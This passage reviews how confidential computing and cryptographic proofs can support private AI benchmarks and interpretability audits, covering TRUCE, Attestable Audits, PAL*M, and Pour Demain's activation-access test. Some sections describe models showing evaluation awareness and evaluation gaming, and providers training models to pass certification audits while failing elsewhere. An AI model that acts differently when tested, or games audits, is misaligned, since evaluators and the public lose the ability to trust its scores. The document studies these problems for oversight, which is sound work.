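The pilot provides much less evidence about secrecy. Reviewers guarding GPT-2, a public model, have no reason to read code suspiciously, and a leak would have done no harm and might have gone unnoticed. Even with public assets, OpenMined could have asked an outsider to try to extract the five questions from the enclave, or AISI could have hidden a deliberate leak in its code to see whether Anthropic's reviewers would spot it. Either exercise would have tested the protection without risk, but Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues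 describe no such attempt. They also publish no score for GPT-2, and five questions could not have produced a meaningful one.

The pilot also does not show whether the two organisations would trust the system with real secrets. PySyft had handled confidential data when only one side had a secret, as at Dailymotion. EleutherAI's *third party evals* describes another such project, in which the AI research group EleutherAI and OpenMined used PySyft to investigate a non-public training dataset that EleutherAI hosted. Persuading two organisations to expose real secrets at the same time is harder, since each has to accept the other's code as well as the enclave.

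OpenMined reached a similar judgement, writing in 2026 that the pilot had given useful feedback on missing features but "did not accomplish the central milestone" of protecting two organisations' actual confidential assets. It claimed that milestone only for PySyft's later use on a proprietary Google model.

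## TRUCE and Attestable Audits, two academic prototypes for private benchmarks

OpenMined's pilot connected two organisations that had already agreed to work together on one test. Academic researchers have worked on a more general problem, with many model owners, many benchmark owners, and outsiders who want to rely on the scores. TRUCE, from Microsoft Research India, appeared in March 2024, some months before the pilot was published. It compares several ways of keeping a benchmark private. Attestable Audits, from the University of Cambridge, followed in June 2025. It publishes signed results that outsiders can check.

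### How test questions end up in training data

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a rule for scoring the answers. Researchers call it contaminated when its items leak into a model's training data. *TRUCE* (Rajore, Chandran and colleagues, 2024) explains that most benchmarks are on the internet, where the crawlers that collect training text can pick them up. Translating a benchmark doesn't necessarily help, since a model that has seen the English original may carry the answer over into another language.

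Researchers also leak benchmarks by sending them to commercial models whose terms allow the company to train on users' conversations. Rajore and colleagues cite a survey that found 42% of the papers it reviewed may have leaked test data to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 this way, for a total of about 4.7 million test items from 263 benchmarks.

Contamination is hard to detect afterwards. One method checks whether a model's training ended before the benchmark came out, but later updates to the model undermine that check. Another shows the model an original test item among several paraphrases and tests whether the model picks the original suspiciously often. This works badly when the paraphrases are poor, which is common outside English. Rajore and colleagues conclude that prevention is better and propose keeping the benchmark private and revealing only the results.

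### Whom to trust with the test

TRUCE supports five arrangements, which differ in whom the parties have to trust.

- The benchmark owner sends its questions to the model through an interface and trusts the model owner not to keep them.
- If the model is open, the benchmark owner downloads it and runs the test. Everyone else trusts the benchmark owner to do so correctly.
- Both sides hand their assets, unencrypted, to a third party that they trust.
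- Both sides encrypt their assets so that only an enclave can open them. The benchmark owner sees neither the weights nor the architecture.
- Each side keeps its asset on its own machine, and the two machines compute the result together by exchanging scrambled messages. This is secure multi-party computation, and it requires no trusted chip or intermediary.

The team built an open-source platform of about 5,000 lines of Python that handles all five. A model owner asks to have a model tested on a listed dataset, and the dataset's owner must agree. The platform then issues a certificate for that one submission, which the parties use to authenticate each other and encrypt their traffic. The score goes to a public leaderboard.

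The platform's own certificate authority signs these certificates, and Rajore and colleagues do not describe either owner checking an attestation report. As described, the owners must trust whoever runs the platform to connect them to a genuine enclave. A real deployment would need to add an attestation check.

### What TRUCE measured

Rajore and colleagues timed four public models on public datasets, using Azure machines with one H100 GPU each. The baseline was an ordinary run on one machine, representing the trusted third party approach. For the enclave, they switched the GPU to confidential mode. For multi-party computation, they connected two machines and used EzPC, a system developed at Microsoft.

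| Model and dataset | Ordinary run, per sample | Enclave, per sample | Enclave overhead | EzPC, per sample | EzPC against ordinary run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base, SST2 | 1.37 ms | 1.61 ms | 18% | 1.3 s | 965 times |
| VGG16 (images), ImageNet | 0.55 ms | 0.58 ms | 5% | 0.33 s | 598 times |
| Airavata (Hindi), IndicXNLI | 8.32 ms | 8.45 ms | 1.6% | 12.2 s | 1,461 times |
| Llama2-7B, Lambada | 52.98 ms | 53.54 ms | 1.1% | 12.3 s | 232 times |

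The enclave overhead was about 1% for the largest model. It was highest, at 18%, for BERT, a small and old language model, but that is only a quarter of a millisecond, and each time is an average over only ten samples. The general pattern fits what Zhu and colleagues found on the same GPU. The paper gives no benchmark scores, so it doesn't show whether the private runs produced the same results as runs outside the enclave.

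### Why computing without a trusted chip costs so much more

An enclave decrypts the data inside protected hardware and computes on it at nearly normal speed. In multi-party computation, no party ever holds the decrypted data. A common method splits each secret number into two random-looking pieces that add up to the original and gives one piece to each party. To add two secret numbers, each party adds its own pieces. To multiply them, the parties have to coordinate, because the product mixes pieces held on different machines, and a language model performs billions of multiplications for every word it produces. Some other functions, such as those that turn a model's raw outputs into probabilities, need even longer exchanges.

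With an enclave, the owners send about 26 gigabytes once to transfer Llama2-7B and its test set, and the evaluation needs no further communication. With EzPC, the same test transfers about 199,000 gigabytes, or 39 per sample. The two machines had a 24-gigabit connection, so the network probably accounts for at least half of the 12.3 seconds EzPC takes per sample. At the measured speeds, all 5,153 samples would take under five minutes in the enclave and about 17.5 hours with EzPC.

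Rajore and colleagues call the EzPC times "tractable", which seems fair for a short test on a fast data-centre network. But two organisations joined by a one-gigabit line would need more than a week just to move the data, and a frontier model would need far more traffic than Llama2-7B. Multi-party computation also has weaknesses that an enclave avoids. Both parties have to know the model's architecture, and the most efficient systems, including EzPC, assume that each party faithfully runs the code it was given. Rajore and colleagues did not test any of the existing versions that drop this assumption.

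### Zero-knowledge proofs of a score

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a computation was done correctly without revealing its secret inputs. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to benchmarks. The model owner publishes a hash of the weights, a score, and a proof that a model with that hash achieved the score. Anyone can check the proof later without trusting a chip maker, and the owner can attach further proofs to individual replies so that customers know they are using the same model. But the owner has to run the model on the questions to produce the proof, so the method solves only half of the double-blind problem, hiding the weights from the evaluator but not the questions from the owner.

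Proofs were very slow at first. South and colleagues needed 2,781 seconds, about 46 minutes, to prove a single inference by a toy language model with 250,000 parameters, and a text needs one such proof for every token, or word fragment, that the model generates. Checking a proof took under three seconds. Later systems are much faster. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured one called zkLLM at 388 seconds for an inference by Llama-2-7B, which is 28,000 times larger than the toy model. *Sable* (2026) reports a further 40- to 64-fold reduction in proving time per parameter and token, though part of the gain comes from a better GPU and Sable does not yet hide the weights. According to the same paper, a system called FlashProve does hide them at a similar speed, taking 0.56 trillionths of a second per active parameter and token. If that rate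 carried over to a model with 7 billion parameters, proving 1,000 tokens would take about four seconds. Proofs remain slow without a GPU. In *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026), proving 16 tokens took from 104 seconds for the small version of GPT-2 to 526 seconds for the large one. Proving time is becoming a weaker reason to choose enclaves over proofs, but the exposure of the questions is still a strong one.

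### Checking a benchmark that nobody may read

Hiding a benchmark creates a new problem, because outsiders can no longer see whether its questions are any good. Rajore and colleagues suggest a spot check. The benchmark owner first makes a cryptographic commitment to every item, which works like a locked box: the auditor can't see inside, and the owner can't change the contents. The auditor then picks κ items at random, has the owner unlock them, and inspects them. If every one is sound, the auditor declares that at least α% of the benchmark is sound. The chance of passing a benchmark that falls short of this is at most about

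(α/100)^κ

With 100 items and a target of 95%, that is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. The price is that the auditor sees 100 questions.

A dishonest owner could still show the auditor a good benchmark and then test models on a bad one. An enclave can prevent this with little extra computation by refusing any benchmark that does not match the commitment. With multi-party computation, the owner would need to supply a zero-knowledge proof instead. Rajore and colleagues report no trial of these audits.

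### The three steps of Attestable Audits

Readers of a TRUCE leaderboard have to trust the platform that posted the scores. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) propose a protocol to let users check that the model answering their questions passed a particular audit. They assume that the model provider keeps its weights secret, that the auditor shares its code and data only with regulators, and that somebody else owns the machines. The protocol has an optional preparation step, an audit and a step for users.

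1. **Prepare.** The provider may want to test a compressed copy of its model, because the full one does not fit in the enclave. It sends the encrypted model to an enclave, which compresses it by quantisation, meaning that it stores each weight with fewer bits. The enclave signs a statement linking the hash of the original to the hash of the copy.
2. **Audit.** The auditor and a regulator agree on the audit code and dataset. Once a new enclave has passed the usual attestation check, the provider uploads the encrypted model and the auditor uploads the encrypted code and data. The enclave runs the audit and produces one aggregate result. It publishes the result with a signed attestation in a transparency log, a public registry designed so that nobody can quietly alter old entries. Then it shuts down.
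3. **Use.** A third enclave downloads the registry entries and loads the provider's model only if its hash matches. A user checks this enclave's report and sends an encrypted prompt. The reply comes with an attestation that ties together the prompt, the reply, the model and the audit result. If the reply is harmful, the user can take the attestation to a regulator as evidence.

In OpenMined's pilot, staff on both sides read the code to guard against leaks. Attestable Audits instead runs the model and the audit code in a sandbox, a restricted area within the enclave, and lets out only the aggregate result. The provider never reads the audit code and relies on the regulator having approved it. This arrangement is sensible, but the paper sets no limit on the size of the result, so a malicious audit program could leak information about the weights through a long, detailed result.

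The paper's text and pseudocode also disagree about what the enclave signs. The text says that the attestation binds the result to the model and the audit, but in the pseudocode the enclave signs only the hashes of the model and the audit and publishes the result separately. If the system were built that way, the registry could show a genuine signature beside a false score. This flaw matters because the system's main purpose is to produce a signed score, but it is simple to fix by including the result in what the enclave signs.

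### The prototype on AWS Nitro Enclaves

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on AWS Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's technology for isolating part of a rented server. They chose it as a lowest common denominator and left versions for Intel, AMD and NVIDIA hardware to later work. This choice meant the prototype had to run the model on the main processor, without a GPU. It also means everyone has to trust a single company, because Amazon both hosts the enclave and vouches for it.

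The researchers tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open 8-billion-parameter model from Meta, compressed to 4 bits per weight. They sent it 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks: MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge; XSum, a test of summarizing news articles; and ToxicChat, which includes attempts to provoke harmful replies. They repeated the tests on two ordinary processor setups and on a GPU, where the model ran at 16 bits per weight.

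| | Enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 8 cores | NVIDIA L40S GPU, 16-bit model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |
| Similarity to reference summaries (XSum) | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Toxic replies (ToxicChat) | 2.4% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 2.6% |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |

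The enclave does not seem to have changed the scores. With 500 questions, chance alone can move an accuracy near 50% by about four points either way, and the three processor runs fall within that range. Schnabl and colleagues attribute the small differences to randomness in how the model picks words, although they also list a fixed random seed, which should have removed most of it. The GPU run scored clearly higher on knowledge and summaries, a gap they attribute to the compression and to a different limit on prompt length. Compression to 4 bits may explain only a small part of that gap, since in a separate comparison the 4-bit model answered 56.2% of MMLU questions correctly and an 8-bit model 57.5%, counting only answers that the scoring program could read.

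The paper's headline claim is that the prototype costs 2.2 times as much as CPU inference and 21.7 times as much as GPU inference. The first figure matches the prices in the table, but 21.7 is actually the ratio between the costs of the ordinary four-core run and the GPU run. The enclave run cost about 48 times as much as the GPU run and was about 110 times slower.

Very little of this overhead comes from the enclave's protection. On the same number of cores, the enclave was only 10% slower. The rest of the factor of 2.2 comes from having to rent a machine twice the size, because Nitro splits a server between the enclave and its host. The remaining factor of about 22 comes from having no GPU. Schnabl and colleagues guess a version on confidential GPUs would have an overhead as small as five times. TRUCE's measurements on the H100 suggest it could be far lower.

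Reliance on a single vendor is harder to fix. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on several kinds of enclave, so that each reader can choose which signature to trust. This makes it harder to pass off a false result as genuine, but it weakens secrecy, because an attacker who breaks any one of the enclaves gets both the model and the test.

### What a registry entry can tell a user

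In TRUCE and in OpenMined's pilot, the result was useful mainly to people who had some reason to trust the participants. A registry entry is evidence for strangers. Suppose a clinic is choosing a chatbot and finds an entry with a model hash, an audit hash, the measurement of the enclave's software, a score of 2.4% toxic replies and a signature that covers all of them. The clinic, or an expert it hires, could establish the following:

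- The signature came from a genuine enclave running that software. The software's source is public, so anyone can rebuild it and compare the measurement.
- The audit was the approved one, provided that the regulator publishes the hash of the version it approved.
- A model with that exact hash got that score.
- The chatbot's replies come from the same model, provided that the vendor serves it from an enclave as in the third step.

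The last condition rarely holds today. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern AI systems in use, finds that neither Google's Vertex AI nor Amazon's Bedrock offers enclave-protected inference through its interface. A customer of an ordinary service would know that some model had passed the audit, but not whether that model was answering their queries.

Even with a perfect entry, the clinic can't see the questions, so it has to trust the regulator's view that they are good ones. If the vendor audited a compressed copy and serves the full model, the enclave can prove how the copy was made but not that the two behave alike. The entry also doesn't show how many times the vendor attempted the audit. The host carries the enclave's messages and could block an unwelcome result, so a vendor could test ten versions and release only one score. Schnabl and colleagues exclude that kind of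 interference from their threat model.

A valid score may also be a poor guide to how a model performs on other prompts. In *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) studied providers that know the audit data in advance. Such a provider could tamper with its training data to build a model that scored over 99% on the audit but under 30% on new samples of the same kind. The cryptography worked as intended, since the model did get the audit score. The attack targets zero-knowledge schemes, but an enclave's signature would not prevent it either. Six of the nine published certification schemes that Luck and colleagues examined were at least partly vulnerable.

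Attestable Audits has a partial defence, because the provider is not supposed to see the audit data. The defence weakens if an auditor reuses the same questions for years and they gradually leak. The prototype lacked it because all its benchmarks were public. Luck and colleagues recommend new test data for each audit, independent of the model and its training data. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) builds a similar rule into a zero-knowledge protocol, in which the auditor chooses the test only after the developer has committed to its weights. The developer sees the questions, but too late to train on them for that audit. Liang and colleagues report a proving time of 131 seconds at 13 billion parameters, counting only the model's main operations. An enclave could follow the same order by publishing the model's hash before it accepts the test.

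### The two prototypes against the opening questions

| Question | TRUCE | Attestable Audits |
|---|---|---|
| Were the assets real secrets? | No. The models and datasets were public. | No. The model and benchmarks were public. |
| Who inspected the code? | The paper describes no inspection. | By design, the regulator approves the audit code and the sandbox contains it. The prototype involved no regulator. |
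| Who checked the attestation? | The paper describes no check. | By design, the provider, the auditor and any user. |
| What left the enclave? | Results for a public leaderboard | One aggregate result and a signature |
| How large was the model? | Up to 7 billion parameters on one GPU | 8 billion parameters at 4 bits, without a GPU |
| What ties it to the deployed model? | Nothing | A hash check in the user's enclave, for which the paper reports no measurements |

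Open models were a reasonable choice for this work because anyone can download Llama and repeat the tests, which makes errors easier to find. The speed of a run also doesn't depend on whether the weights are secret. But as in OpenMined's pilot, nobody had to trust the system with a real secret. The researchers also seem to have played every role themselves, so these prototypes provide even less evidence than the pilot of how two wary organisations would behave.

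### PAL\*M and signed evaluations on a GPU

*PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) is the closest successor to Attestable Audits and adds the GPU that the earlier system lacked. It signs statements about a model's training, evaluation and use. It grew out of *Laminator* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024), a project by some of the same researchers that used Intel SGX to sign facts for a model card, the summary sheet that developers publish with a model. Duddu and colleagues preferred enclaves to multi-party computation because the latter needs a live exchange with every person who wants to verify a result. Laminator ran classifiers on the main processor, while PAL\*M pairs Intel TDX with an H100 GPU.

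Its "proof of evaluation" covers hashes of the model, the test dataset and the score, along with the GPU's own attestation. Signing the score avoids the mismatch in the Attestable Audits pseudocode. The tests used three open models of 4 to 8 billion parameters and all 57 subjects of MMLU. Llama-3.1-8B finished in just under eight minutes.

Chantasantitam and colleagues compared these runs with the same runs in the same enclave without the signing system, so their overhead is the cost of producing the evidence and leaves out the cost of the enclave. When the whole dataset fitted in protected memory, the extra time was about 1–3% of that baseline. It rose to about 8–13% when the dataset stayed on an ordinary disk. A dishonest host could swap items on the disk between the moment the enclave hashes the dataset and the moment it uses it, so the system hashes each item as it reads it. (The paper's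 own percentages are slightly lower because it divides by the total time instead of the baseline.)

Signing individual replies, as the third step of Attestable Audits requires, can add much more time. Answering a single question with Llama took 43 seconds instead of 15, almost entirely because the system had to hash the model first. Over a session of 50 questions, the extra time fell to 13% because the system hashed the model only once.

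The system does less to protect secrecy. It lets a model owner prove a score to outsiders without showing them the weights or the dataset. But whoever requests the test sends the data to the model owner's machine, where the untrusted host software saves it to disk. The paper describes no encryption that would stop the owner from reading it. An evaluator who wants to keep unpublished questions private would still need the encrypted upload from Attestable Audits.

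## Pour Demain's test of access to model internals, 2026

The evaluations described so far scored a model's answers to questions. In 2026 Pour Demain, a non-profit AI policy think tank in Brussels, tested whether an evaluator could also study a model's internal signals inside an enclave. It used a platform built by Tinfoil, a confidential computing company. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026) describe the test in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, on Tinfoil's blog. They have a product to sell, but they published enough timings, including some unflattering ones, for a reader to check their reasoning.

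According to OpenMined's *Model Access for Evaluations*, Pour Demain had argued in an earlier policy brief on the EU AI Act's codes of practice that black-box testing was insufficient, and had cited OpenMined's pilot with the UK institute as one way to gain deeper access securely. Alejandro Tlaie, who led Pour Demain to Tinfoil's platform, had co-written with Farrell the 2025 paper on securing such evaluations.

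### A property that prompts may miss

A model that recognises it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, may behave better than it would in ordinary use. Evaluators can sometimes read the model's suspicion in its chain of thought, the reasoning text it produces before an answer. Apollo Research (2026), an organisation that tests models for developers and governments, argues that evaluators need white-box access because a model can also be aware of a test without saying so. Asking the model directly is little help because the same awareness could shape its reply.

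Access to activations gives the evaluator two more options. One is a probe, a small classifier trained on activations from cases with known labels, such as obvious tests and ordinary conversations. The other is steering, which means adding a chosen pattern of numbers to the activations while the model runs. An evaluator could use steering to weaken the model's internal signal that it is being tested, then check whether its behaviour gets worse. Apollo cites the alignment evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview as an example of evaluators using steering.

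These methods provide evidence but not proof. *vLLM-Lens*, the announcement of the software used in Pour Demain's test, defines them as attempts to find or change information in a model without fully understanding how the model processes it. A probe may therefore respond to something that tends to accompany awareness, such as the stilted wording of test questions, rather than to awareness itself.

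The same announcement cites work by Read and colleagues as a reason to run large models in the enclave. They found evaluation gaming in GLM-5, which has about 750 billion parameters, and evaluation awareness in Kimi K2.5, which has a trillion, but did not find the same behaviours in smaller models. The 8-billion-parameter models used in the academic prototypes may be too small to show them.

### The instrumentation interface

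Pour Demain's whitepaper, as McCann-Sayles and Verma summarise it, proposes a fixed set of tools that the evaluator can use on the model inside the enclave:

- Activation capture copies out the numbers that the model computes at chosen layers.
- Representation steering changes those numbers during a run.
- Expert-routing analysis records which parts of the model handle each token. Many large models consist partly of sub-networks called experts, and use only a few of them at a time. GLM-5.1, for example, sends each token to 8 of 256 experts, according to Vultr's *GLM 5.1*, a cloud company's guide to running it.
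- Input gradients can guide a search for prompts that defeat a model's safeguards, which makes them useful to an evaluator as well as to an attacker.

None of these four tools gives evaluators the model's weights. Together they provide less than the "de facto white-box" access that Casper and colleagues defined, which includes fine-tuning. An evaluator therefore could not use them to test whether a little extra training would bring back a dangerous skill.

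A fixed interface should require much less review. In OpenMined's pilot, staff at both organisations had to read the evaluation code before each run. With a standard interface, the model owner could inspect it once and then accept any request that stays within it. The evaluator could also keep its choice of layers and probes private, provided the probes run where the owner can't see them.

*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, an abstract for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, describes nearly the same system. Its version combines confidential computing with a standardised "Evaluation Instrumentation Interface" and a "governed egress pipeline", a controlled exit that every result has to pass through. The abstract names neither its authors nor Pour Demain. Judging by how closely the designs match, it is probably Pour Demain's work or closely related to it.

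The inconsistent labels for this access are confusing. McCann-Sayles and Verma call the tested access both "gray box" and "limited white box", and the abstract calls its own version "de facto glass-box". *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, recommends that developers, evaluators and policymakers agree on shared terms for levels of access. For now, a list of permitted operations is more informative than any label.

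### Threats and places to run the test

The ICML abstract mentions a formal threat model but does not set it out. McCann-Sayles and Verma describe much the same fears on each side as Bucknall and colleagues did. They add that even the size of the weights file or of the serving code can be sensitive.

In a question-and-answer test, the hardest leak to prevent is the model owner's code copying the evaluator's prompts. When the evaluator is entitled to see activations, the model owner has as much to worry about as the evaluator. Its protection depends on the egress rules, which in Pour Demain's design restrict and monitor what the evaluator exports.

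The abstract also mentions three "deployment topologies", which distribute trust differently so that as many developers as possible will take part. It does not name them, but the roles suggest some obvious candidates. The developer could run the enclave in its own data centre, which would keep the encrypted weights on its premises but put the evaluator's prompts on a machine that the developer can physically tamper with. If the evaluator ran the enclave, it could physically tamper with the machine holding the developer's weights. If an outside operator ran it, neither party would have that physical access, but both would have to trust the operator. Pour Demain's use of Tinfoil's platform comes closest to the outside-operator arrangement.

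### What ran on Tinfoil's platform

The test model was GLM-5.1, an open-weights model with about 744 billion parameters, running on eight NVIDIA H200 GPUs. It is by far the largest model used in any of the demonstrations to date, and the first that needed more than one GPU. The test probably used a compressed copy, because the standard 16-bit version needs about 1,490 gigabytes for its weights alone and eight H200s hold about 1,130 gigabytes in total. In vLLM's guide to serving the model, *GLM-5.1*, the 16-bit version runs on 16 GPUs in two machines. An 8-bit version exists and would fit on eight.

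McCann-Sayles and Verma do not explain how the platform protected traffic among the eight GPUs. Blackwell GPUs encrypt the links between them, but the H200 is from the previous generation. A developer with secret weights would want to know this before joining such a test.

For instrumentation, Pour Demain used vllm-lens, an open-source library from the UK AI Security Institute. It plugs into vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models. The library's documentation, *vLLM-lens*, describes how a request travels through it:

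1. The evaluator sends an ordinary prompt with an extra field, which names the layers to record or supplies a vector for steering.
2. The library attaches hooks to the model. A hook is a small piece of Python code that runs each time the model reaches a certain point.
3. The server normally handles several requests together, so the library works out which activations belong to which request.
4. It copies those activations from the GPU to the main processor's memory and compresses them without loss.
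5. It returns them to the evaluator along with the model's reply.

In the last step, the library by default gives raw activations to whoever asked for them, which is the opposite of egress control. McCann-Sayles and Verma write that Pour Demain also demonstrated its whitepaper's access-control and governance layer, which would have to sit between the library and the evaluator. They give no details of the layer's rules or limits and describe no attempt to get around it.

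Hooks raise another difficulty because they run inside the program that holds the weights, so hostile hook code could read the weights. Exposing signals but not parameters therefore depends on evaluators using only the hooks provided. In vllm-lens, adding a new kind of hook means editing the library's source, so both parties could rule this out by keeping the source unchanged and checking its measurement.

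The test also seems to have covered only part of the proposed interface. According to the vllm-lens announcement, the library works only on the residual stream, the running list of numbers for each token that every layer reads and adds to. This is enough for activation capture and steering, but expert routing happens elsewhere in the model, and gradients require a backward calculation that a server built only to generate text doesn't perform. Someone could have extended the library, but McCann-Sayles and Verma don't mention an extension.

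| Part of the design | Status |
|---|---|
| Enclave large enough for a 744-billion-parameter model | Ran |
| Activation capture | Ran, with timings |
| Steering | The library supports it; McCann-Sayles and Verma report no steering result |
| Expert routing and input gradients | Probably still design |
| Access control and egress rules | Pour Demain demonstrated a version, according to Tinfoil |
| Finding about the model's safety | None reported |

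The ICML abstract makes weaker claims than Tinfoil's post. It describes the confidential-computing layer as "production-ready" but the instrumentation layer as a concrete design that still needs implementation and empirical validation. The two accounts are compatible if Pour Demain's test was a first, partial implementation. McCann-Sayles and Verma conclude that tools written without enclaves in mind "work well enough". That is a fair reading of the timings, which give little evidence about whether the controls would hold.

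GLM-5.1's weights are public, so nobody could steal anything in this test. This also made one of Tinfoil's claims easier to satisfy. McCann-Sayles and Verma say that auditors using such a system know they are testing the correct weights. An auditor can check this for GLM-5.1 by downloading the published file and comparing hashes, but with a secret model would learn only the hash of whatever file the developer chose to load.

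### Where the time went

McCann-Sayles and Verma say that confidential computing added 33–38% overhead when GLM-5.1 ran with vllm-lens. Their breakdown shows that only the lower figure, 33.4%, is for GLM-5.1. The higher figure comes from runs on an unnamed, presumably smaller model. They give times in seconds only for these runs, and the last column below is calculated from those times.

| Configuration | Enclave mode off | Enclave mode on | Enclave overhead | Enclave run against the ordinary 0.445 s |
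|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM as normally used | 0.445 s | 0.494 s | 11% | 1.1 times |
| vLLM with CUDA Graphs off, no vllm-lens | 1.589 s | 2.114 s | 33% | 4.8 times |
| vLLM with vllm-lens | 1.567 s | 2.168 s | 38% | 4.9 times |

The cause is how the main processor directs the GPU. Producing a single token takes hundreds of operations, and in eager mode, the simplest mode, the processor issues them one at a time. To save time, vLLM normally uses CUDA Graphs, a feature that records the whole sequence of operations once so that the GPU can replay it on a single instruction per token.

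Replaying a CUDA Graphs recording doesn't run the Python code in the hooks, so vllm-lens has to turn CUDA Graphs off. The processor then again issues hundreds of instructions per token. As in Zhu and colleagues' benchmark, most of the slowdown from enclave mode comes from encrypted traffic between the processor and the GPU, and there are far more transfers without CUDA Graphs. Enclave mode added 0.049 seconds to the ordinary run and 0.525 seconds, nearly eleven times as much, to the run in eager mode (without CUDA Graphs).

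The control in the middle row of the table does not use vllm-lens and still shows an overhead of 33%, so most of the effect comes from eager mode. McCann-Sayles and Verma attribute at most a few percentage points to the hooks. They do not report how often they repeated each run, and outside the enclave the run with hooks was slightly faster than the one without them, so even that difference may be noise. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* supports the general explanation. It says that the delay in submitting work securely to the GPU is often the larger source of slowdown in inference, and that small units of work are slowed most.

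The 38% figure leaves out the larger part of the slowdown because its baseline already includes the instrumentation. An ordinary run takes 0.445 seconds. Adding vllm-lens raises the time to 1.567 seconds, or 3.5 times as long, and enclave mode then raises it to 2.168 seconds. About 65% of the added 1.72 seconds comes from the instrumentation and 35% from the enclave. On these numbers, an instrumented test in an enclave takes nearly five times as long as an ordinary run. McCann-Sayles and Verma do not publish the times needed to calculate this ratio for GLM-5.1.

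The slowdown would probably be smaller in a serious audit. The vllm-lens developers found that their library was only about 20% slower than plain vLLM when they generated 1,000 completions with a 30-billion-parameter model and recorded one layer. A likely reason for the difference is batching, since each instruction sets off more computing when the GPU works on many requests at once. The times in the Tinfoil post look like those of short single requests, though McCann-Sayles and Verma do not state the batch size. *EnclaveX* (2026), a separate benchmark of confidential GPUs, found that the overhead in tokens per second fell from 63% to 35% as the batches grew.

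Those last figures, which involve no interpretability tools, also cast doubt on Tinfoil's statement that confidential computing typically adds 5–7% to production inference. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* found that requests took about 21% longer with one model and 27–30% longer with another. GLM-5.1 fell within Tinfoil's range, at 6.7%, but the unnamed model in the same post did not. The range seems achievable for a large model on well-tuned software but optimistic as a general rule.

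Running time is unlikely to decide whether anyone uses the method. The vllm-lens developers also ran three lie-detection probes over 371 samples with GLM-5, outside any enclave and on 20 H100 GPUs, in 5 minutes and 43 seconds. A 33% overhead would raise that to about seven and a half minutes. The slowdown also looks fixable. McCann-Sayles and Verma suggest using eager mode only for the layers being captured and leaving CUDA Graphs on for the rest. *Language Model Security Modules* (2026) goes further. Its system for monitoring models in use builds the copying step into the compiled model, so the CUDA Graph recording includes that step and every replay repeats it. The same technique might work in an enclave, although the captured data would still have to cross the encrypted link to be analysed off the GPU.

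### How much of the model leaves with the activations

The size of an export is easy to estimate:

bytes exported = tokens × layers recorded × numbers per token per layer × bytes per number

The following arithmetic uses the 371-sample probe test as an example. It assumes 1,000 tokens per sample, 80 layers, 6,000 numbers per token at each layer, and 2 bytes per number. The dimensions are rough assumptions for a model of GLM-5.1's size. GLM-5.1's weights take about 744 gigabytes at one byte each.

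| What leaves the enclave | Size | Share of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Three probe scores per sample | 2.2 kilobytes | Less than a hundred-millionth |
| One activation vector, for one token at one layer | 12 kilobytes | About a sixty-millionth |
| One layer, every token | 4.5 gigabytes | 0.6% |
| All layers, every token | 356 gigabytes | 48% |

With a one-gigabyte cap, an export can't contain a full copy of a 744-gigabyte file unless the file compresses extraordinarily well. The cap has to cover all of an evaluator's tests together, because about 170 single-layer exports would add up to the size of the weights.

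Below that ceiling, the size of an export is a poor guide to what an evaluator could learn from it. Pour Demain's experiments did not test the rest of this argument, which is based on how such models work. Much of a 356-gigabyte export would be repetitive and of little use for rebuilding the model, and a much smaller, well-chosen export could be more useful. Suppose one component multiplies its input x by a 6,000 × 6,000 matrix W to give y = Wx. With 6,000 sufficiently varied inputs and their outputs, an evaluator can solve for all 36 million entries of W, apart from rounding errors. Those inputs and outputs take up about 144 megabytes, or 0.02% of the size of the model's weights.

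Recovering the weights from the residual stream is harder, because each layer mixes information between tokens, applies operations that are not simple multiplications, and sends different tokens to different experts. But an evaluator could still do harm without the exact weights, by using activations to help train an imitation of the model. Activations give the imitator far more to copy than the model's answers do.

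The same problem is worse with gradients. If a model only multiplied each input by a weight and added up the results, its input gradient would be the list of weights, and one request would reveal them all. A deep network leaks more slowly because the gradient gives only the local slope around one input. An egress rule that counted bytes would still treat a gradient the same as an equally long list of harmless scores.

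Some details of a model's architecture fit in so little data that no realistic limit on output volume would protect them. The length of a single activation vector reveals the model's width, and a log of expert choices would soon show how many experts the model has and how many it uses at a time. *Double Blind Evals*, which reports a black-box test of a proprietary Google model, lists software to mask the internal architecture as future work.

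The safest rule would be to keep activations inside the enclave, train and run the probes there, and release only the scores. This would suit an evaluator who already has a method and needs only the scores. It would be much less useful to one who suspects a problem but doesn't yet know what to look for, because that usually involves examining the raw activations by hand.

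## Google DeepMind's double-blind evaluation of Gemini, 2026

On 27 August 2026 Google DeepMind and four partners announced that two outside evaluators had tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite inside an enclave, using prompts that Google was not supposed to see. The model is the cheapest and fastest in its family, and Google has never released its weights. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit launched in January 2026 to develop audits of AI companies, tested it with unreleased prompts from MLCommons, a consortium that publishes AI benchmarks. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then tested it with its own set of prompts. OpenMined supplied the software, a newer version of the PySyft library it had used in its 2024 pilot.

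The earlier demonstrations all used public models. In this one, both Google and the owners of the prompts had something to lose, although Google risked much less.

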